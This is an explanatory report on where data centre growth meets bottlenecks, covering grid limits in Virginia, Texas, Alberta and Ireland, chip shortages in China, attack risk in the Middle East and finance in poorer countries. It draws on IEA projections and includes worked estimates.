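The IEA published its next major projections, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, on 19 November. Euronews reported that data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' existing and announced policies. That would mean average growth of almost 16% a year from 2025, compared with 14% in the Base Case.

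The increase of about 50 TWh is small, equivalent to an average draw of less than 6 GW and to about a sixth of the gap between the Base Case and the Lift-Off Case of 2025. Some of it may be rounding, since the new figure is approximate. By November, the IEA also had seven more months of information on investment and server shipments.

A difference in definition could also be involved. In April, Spencer and colleagues projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030 and that power plants would generate more than 1,000 TWh to supply them. Generation is higher because grids lose some electricity on the way. But Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, describes the new figure as consumption, so a modest upward revision is the more likely explanation.

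Reports on the new outlook give more attention to grids than to chips. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, relays the IEA's warning that the surge in data centre investment is pushing power grids close to their limits. Fewer than 100 projects could together need as much power as Britain uses at peak demand. This emphasis on grids is natural in a publication about energy and does not mean that the IEA now considers memory less of a constraint.

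The outlook does add competition from other users as a reason to expect grid shortages to last. The IEA expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 in all three of its scenarios, 金融界 reports. Air conditioners draw most of their power during heatwaves, when many grids have the least spare capacity. The agency also believes the energy crisis caused by the war in the Middle East is speeding up the switch from fuels to electricity (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*).

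Data centres are a small part of this competition worldwide, accounting for slightly less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the April report. AI companies caused the memory shortage, so memory could become plentiful within a year or two if they cut their orders, but grid operators would still have to connect the other 90% of demand growth.

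## Where do the bottlenecks bite hardest?

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but as much as 20% to 30% in some of the states, cities and regions where they cluster, according to Spencer and colleagues. Grid bottlenecks are worst in and around these places. Elsewhere, the main obstacle may be a shortage of chips, the risk of war or a lack of money.

Growth that hardly matters worldwide can overwhelm a regional grid. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. If it doubles everywhere and all other demand stays the same, total demand rises by the share that data centres have now:

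World, with a 1.5% share: 1.5% more electricity over five years

Region with a 25% share: 25% more over five years, or 4.6% a year

Data centres alone would make this region's electricity demand grow 1.5 times as fast as world demand, which grew by 3% in 2025. Electric cars and air conditioners will add more to world demand than data centres, but they are spread across a country. The IEA notes in *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report, that data centres are concentrated in a few places, which can make them harder to connect.

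A severe local bottleneck may still have little effect on the world total. In the 2025 projections, two countries account for nearly 80% of the growth to 2030:

| Region | Growth in data centre electricity use, 2024–2030 | Increase | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 240 TWh | 130% | 45% |
| China | 175 TWh | 170% | 33% |
| Europe | more than 45 TWh | 70% | about 9% |
| Japan | 15 TWh | 80% | 3% |

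The projected world total for 2030 has hardly changed since then, so the proportions are probably still about right. A delay of a year or two across the United States would therefore reduce global data centre growth more than a complete stop in Ireland or Singapore.

### How the IEA identifies clusters

Companies build data centres close together to be near customers, fibre-optic cables and strong power lines, and to get the tax breaks that some places offer. Spencer and colleagues define a cluster as data centres with a combined designed capacity of at least 500 MW within a radius of 100 km. They identified clusters by applying DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for finding dense groups of points, to project data from the research firm BNEF.

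Roughly, the algorithm draws a 100 km circle around each site and checks whether the circle contains enough capacity. If it does, the sites inside form a cluster, and clusters that share sites merge. Suppose three data centres of 300 MW each stand in a line, 80 km apart. The circles around the first and third both include the second, which brings each to 600 MW. Because the second site is in both clusters, all three end up in one cluster, although the first and third are 160 km apart.

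Existing clusters hold around 60% of the world's data centre capacity. They will also get around 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of the capacity announced but not yet started. These projects would also create new clusters. Together, existing and new clusters would hold over 65% of all capacity when current construction is finished, and over 70% if developers build everything they have announced.

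The established hubs' share of construction is slightly higher than their share of existing capacity, so full grids have not driven developers out of them. Their lower share of announced projects could mean that developers are starting to look elsewhere, or that projects in established hubs reach construction more often. Spencer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: data centres are getting bigger, and fewer of them fit near existing hubs.

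A single campus can now exceed 500 MW, so some of the "new clusters" may be one very large project in the countryside. The method is also too coarse to find a particular bottleneck, because a circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, and may contain both a substation with no spare capacity and another with plenty.

### Large AI data centres and American cities

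AI training doesn't need to be near the people who use the model, so developers could in principle build training centres wherever power is available. To find out whether they do, Spencer and colleagues examined 21 large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. They found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people.

This is a fairly weak test of closeness to cities, because the United States has more than 300 cities of that size and a site 65 km from one of the smaller ones can be on farmland. Still, the result shows that developers are not choosing empty deserts, probably because they need construction workers, roads, fibre and an existing transmission line.

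Data centres put the most strain on the grids of small cities. Once complete, the smallest of the 21 data centres will use as much electricity as 600,000 households, and the largest as much as 5 million households. A city of 100,000 people has only about 40,000 households, so even the smallest data centre would use 15 times as much electricity as all its homes. The local utility planned its substations and lines for the city, so it has to build what is in effect a second, much larger grid.

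Utilities also have little time to do this. The floor space of the 21 sites tripled in 18 months, and their estimated capacity now exceeds 6 GW. That estimate assumes that finished floor space will hold servers, so it would be too high if any buildings stood idle for lack of power or chips.

By November 2026 the IEA was tracking 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, 金融界 reported. The original 21 sites had tripled theirs in 18 months, equivalent to a little more than fourfold growth in two years. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the group of 93 includes smaller projects, which developers can finish sooner. The 93 sites would need about 50 GW in total, an average of 540 MW, which is below the smallest of the original 21.

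### Virginia, Ohio, Texas and Alberta

Northern Virginia has the world's most important cluster of data centres, and nearly all the projects planned there are inside it or right next to it. Nearly all new capacity in Ohio will also enlarge existing clusters. Developers benefit from the fibre networks already in place, but each new data centre needs power from lines that already serve many others. Reinforcing those lines often means building through suburbs, where residents object.

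Both states are also in PJM's territory, which is short of power plants, so a developer in Northern Virginia needs a stronger local grid and more generation somewhere in PJM. Local opposition is a serious obstacle too, but much of it is to power lines and higher bills, so it partly results from the power shortage.

In Texas, most additional capacity will form new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, and some will go to areas close to energy resources. Texas offers land and cheap power, and the first developer to build in an area may find a line with spare capacity, though this advantage won't last if many others follow. Rural areas near gas fields or wind farms may also have plenty of generation but only weak lines, so data centres there would have to wait for new ones. Most Texas projects have not yet reached that stage, because ERCOT is still sorting through requests for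 more than five times its record peak demand.

Alberta, in western Canada, had a similar rush after its government tried to attract data centres. Developers asked to connect 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. To keep the system reliable, the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW, 7.5% of what developers had requested. If the operator divided this in proportion to the requests, a developer who wanted 400 MW would get 30 MW, too little for the planned data centre.

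Developers learn early under a cap that most of them will have to wait or go elsewhere, instead of hoping for years in a long queue. But the operator still needs some test of readiness to identify the projects most likely to be built. More places may soon have to choose between these approaches. According to 金融界, the IEA warned in November that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak.

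### Ireland's conditions for new data centres

Ireland requires large new data centres to come with power plants. The policy replaces rules from November 2021, when the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator, told grid operators to offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate, but its criteria were so strict that they acted as one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

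The CRU published its new policy on 12 December 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) describes the policy's purpose as letting data centres apply again while balancing security of supply, grid constraints and national emissions targets. By then, some developers had waited four years for workable rules, not counting any time needed for studies or construction.

The main criteria apply to data centres with connections above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. Developers must provide new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data centre's annual use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the power plants must also supply homes and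 businesses, and that grid operators must consider whether electricity is short in the area.

The renewable condition is demanding. A 100 MW data centre with an average load of 70% uses 613 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year:

80% of 613 GWh ≈ 490 GWh

1 MW of onshore wind at 30% of its maximum output: 0.3 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.6 GWh a year

490 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 190 MW of wind turbines

Matching 80% of annual use does not help the grid on a windless winter evening, so the policy also calls for plants that can run on demand. Most of these will probably burn gas, which could move the shortage from the electricity grid to the gas network.

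This may already be happening in Ireland. The CRU calculates that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than the country has. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports the CRU's warning that Ireland will struggle to get enough gas in extreme cold. Data centres will therefore be able to buy cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions to their supply.

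This works like a non-firm grid connection, but cold weather that causes a gas shortage also raises demand for electricity, much of which comes from gas. A data centre that loses its gas at such a time can't safely switch to the grid, so it will have to use stored fuel or cut its computing.

Developers are still unhappy with the delays. An industry lobbyist argued in October that slow grid connections deter investment and that the government could solve the problems with the "stroke of a pen", according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). The government could change the rules that way, but this would not build power lines or secure more gas. A parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres may account for about 35% of Ireland's electricity demand by 2035, The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reported.

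The policy also faces a legal challenge. In November 2026 the CRU denied in the High Court that it had breached climate law, arguing that its main role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026)). If the CRU loses, developers could face another period without settled rules.

### Europe's other hubs

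Dublin is one of five established European hubs, along with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris. Planned data centres are more spread out in Europe than in any other region with large clusters, probably because the grids in the old hubs are full. Governments that want data centres in their own countries may also contribute. Conditions on new grid users elsewhere, such as Britain's readiness test, have so far been milder than Ireland's.

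The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which means adding twice the present capacity. Spencer and colleagues put the capacity implied by the EU's project pipeline at 2.3 times what is installed now, and consider it critical to overcome energy constraints. If the 2.3 refers only to new projects, developers must complete 87% of them to reach the goal, which would be a remarkable success rate. If it includes existing data centres, the EU will miss the goal even if every project is completed, unless developers announce more.

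### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore paused new data centre projects in 2019. It has since invited applications for 200 MW of new capacity, a third of what the smallest of the 21 American sites will have. The immediate constraint is government permission, but the government presumably limits data centres because a small island has little room for them or for the power plants they need.

Much of the growth has gone elsewhere in the region. Developers have proposed more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia, 30 times what Singapore is offering. Malaysia, which has special incentives for AI data centres, is a key driver of this growth. The IEA's 2025 report treats Singapore and southern Malaysia as a single hub. A pause in one place can therefore move data centres across a border without much reducing their number.

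金融界 reports that the IEA now expects Southeast Asian governments to rely on coal for longer than it previously thought, partly because of demand for power from data centres and air conditioning.

### China has power but lacks chips

Unlike Virginia, China has abundant energy, but US export controls restrict its access to the best American chips, and its own industry cannot yet replace them. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

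SpaceX had the chips for Colossus 2 but had to bring in dozens of temporary gas turbines to power them. At Horinger, more power would not help unless Huawei could also make more chips.

The IEA's projection that Chinese data centres will use 170% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024 is consistent with a chip shortage, because electricity use is a poor measure of computing when chips differ in efficiency. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much electricity for the same calculation, a site with 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity would use 14% as much power. China has plenty of power to run less efficient chips, while an American developer with a fixed grid connection needs the most efficient chips available. Chinese data centres also run many conventional servers, which don't need the scarce chips.

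The Chinese government is still expanding the sector. In 2025 it registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each. A Blackwell rack uses 1.8 kW per chip, at which rate 10,000 chips need only 18 MW, so a cluster can meet this threshold and still be tiny by American standards. The government has also commissioned a large upgrade of the fibre network for its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which moves computing for the crowded eastern cities to western regions. If the programme works, it will relieve a bottleneck that is harder to avoid in Virginia.

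Senior Chinese officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. Local governments and companies may be building more data centres than customers want. A chip shortage could also explain the warnings and cancellations, because customers have little use for a data centre without good chips. Spencer and colleagues don't attribute either to chips, so the evidence for a chip constraint comes mainly from Epoch AI's comparison.

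### The Middle East and the risk of attack

Developers plan almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East. The gigawatt-scale projects among them would have about ten times the capacity of all the data centres now operating in the region. Most projects of this size worldwide are at a very early stage, and cancelling a single one could change a country's outlook.

The IEA reports that data centres became targets during the 2026 conflict. This risk differs from the other bottlenecks because an attack can destroy years of construction in minutes, and developers can't prevent it by paying more or ordering earlier. The largest data centres under construction will cost $20 billion to $50 billion each, so each one puts a lot of money at risk in one place.

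Even a small risk is expensive at that scale. Suppose investors in a 1 GW AI data centre that costs $45 billion believe it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed:

Expected loss: 1% × $45 billion = $450 million a year

Electricity at $60 per MWh and 70% average load: about $370 million a year

The expected loss exceeds the whole electricity bill, so even free power would not offset it. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real risk varies greatly between countries and over time. Owners could reduce the potential loss by splitting the computing among several smaller sites, but training a large model is harder when the chips are far apart.

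The IEA expects the crisis could influence where companies build, but it hasn't estimated by how much. Lenders and insurers will probably determine the effect, since they can refuse to finance or insure a project long before a government changes its plans.

### Countries with few data centres

Countries with 60% of the world's people have just 9% of its data centre capacity. Per person, that is about a fifteenth of what the rest of the world has:

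(9% ÷ 60%) ÷ (91% ÷ 40%) ≈ 0.07

In 2024, data centres used less than 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity per person in Africa and around 540 kWh per person in the United States. In 2025, the IEA projected that these figures would rise to slightly less than 2 kWh and over 1,200 kWh by 2030. It projected more than 25 kWh per person for South Africa in 2030, well above the rest of the continent.

Long connection queues form where developers already want to build. In many poorer countries, other obstacles can deter developers before they seek a connection. An AI data centre costs about as much there as in a rich country, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Interest rates are usually higher, and an unreliable grid adds the cost of backup power. A large data centre can also be too big for a small grid. If peak demand is 2,000 MW, a 500 MW data centre adds a quarter to it, and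 a fault that suddenly disconnects the data centre could destabilise the whole system.

Governments are trying to attract investment with tax incentives and with data localisation rules, which require companies to store certain data within the country. These rules guarantee some demand for local data centres, but mostly for ordinary storage and business software, which need far less power than AI training. India has better prospects than most, with new tax incentives in its 2026 budget and a growing project pipeline. Indonesia also has many projects, but many are at an early stage.

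### The main bottleneck in each place

The IEA doesn't name a dominant bottleneck for each place. In the table, "IEA" marks constraints the agency itself identifies, and "inferred" marks choices based on the evidence rather than the agency's own judgement.

| Place | Dominant bottleneck | Evidence | Latest status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia and Ohio | Grid and power plant capacity | Nearly all new capacity enlarges existing hubs | PJM's proposed connection rules await federal approval | Inferred |
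| Texas | Connection studies and approvals | Requests exceed five times record peak demand | ERCOT aims to finish the state audit in December 2026 | IEA on the queue; its dominance is inferred |
| Alberta | Grid capacity | Requests for 16 GW exceeded peak demand | Temporary 1.2 GW cap, set in 2025 | IEA |
| Ireland | Grid capacity, increasingly also gas | New data centres must bring generation | High Court case in November 2026 | Inferred from the regulator's rules and warnings |
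| Other European hubs | Grid capacity | Energy constraints could prevent the EU from building its pipeline | European Grids Package awaits approval | IEA for the EU; inferred for each hub |
| Singapore | Government permission | Pause on new projects from 2019 | Applications invited for 200 MW | Inferred |
| China | Advanced chips | Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity | Warnings against overinvestment; many projects cancelled | Epoch AI |
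| Middle East | Physical security | Attacks on data centres in 2026 | Almost 10 GW planned | IEA calls it a key risk; its dominance is inferred |
| Countries with few data centres | Finance and reliable power | 60% of the world's people, 9% of capacity | New tax incentives in India and elsewhere | Inferred |
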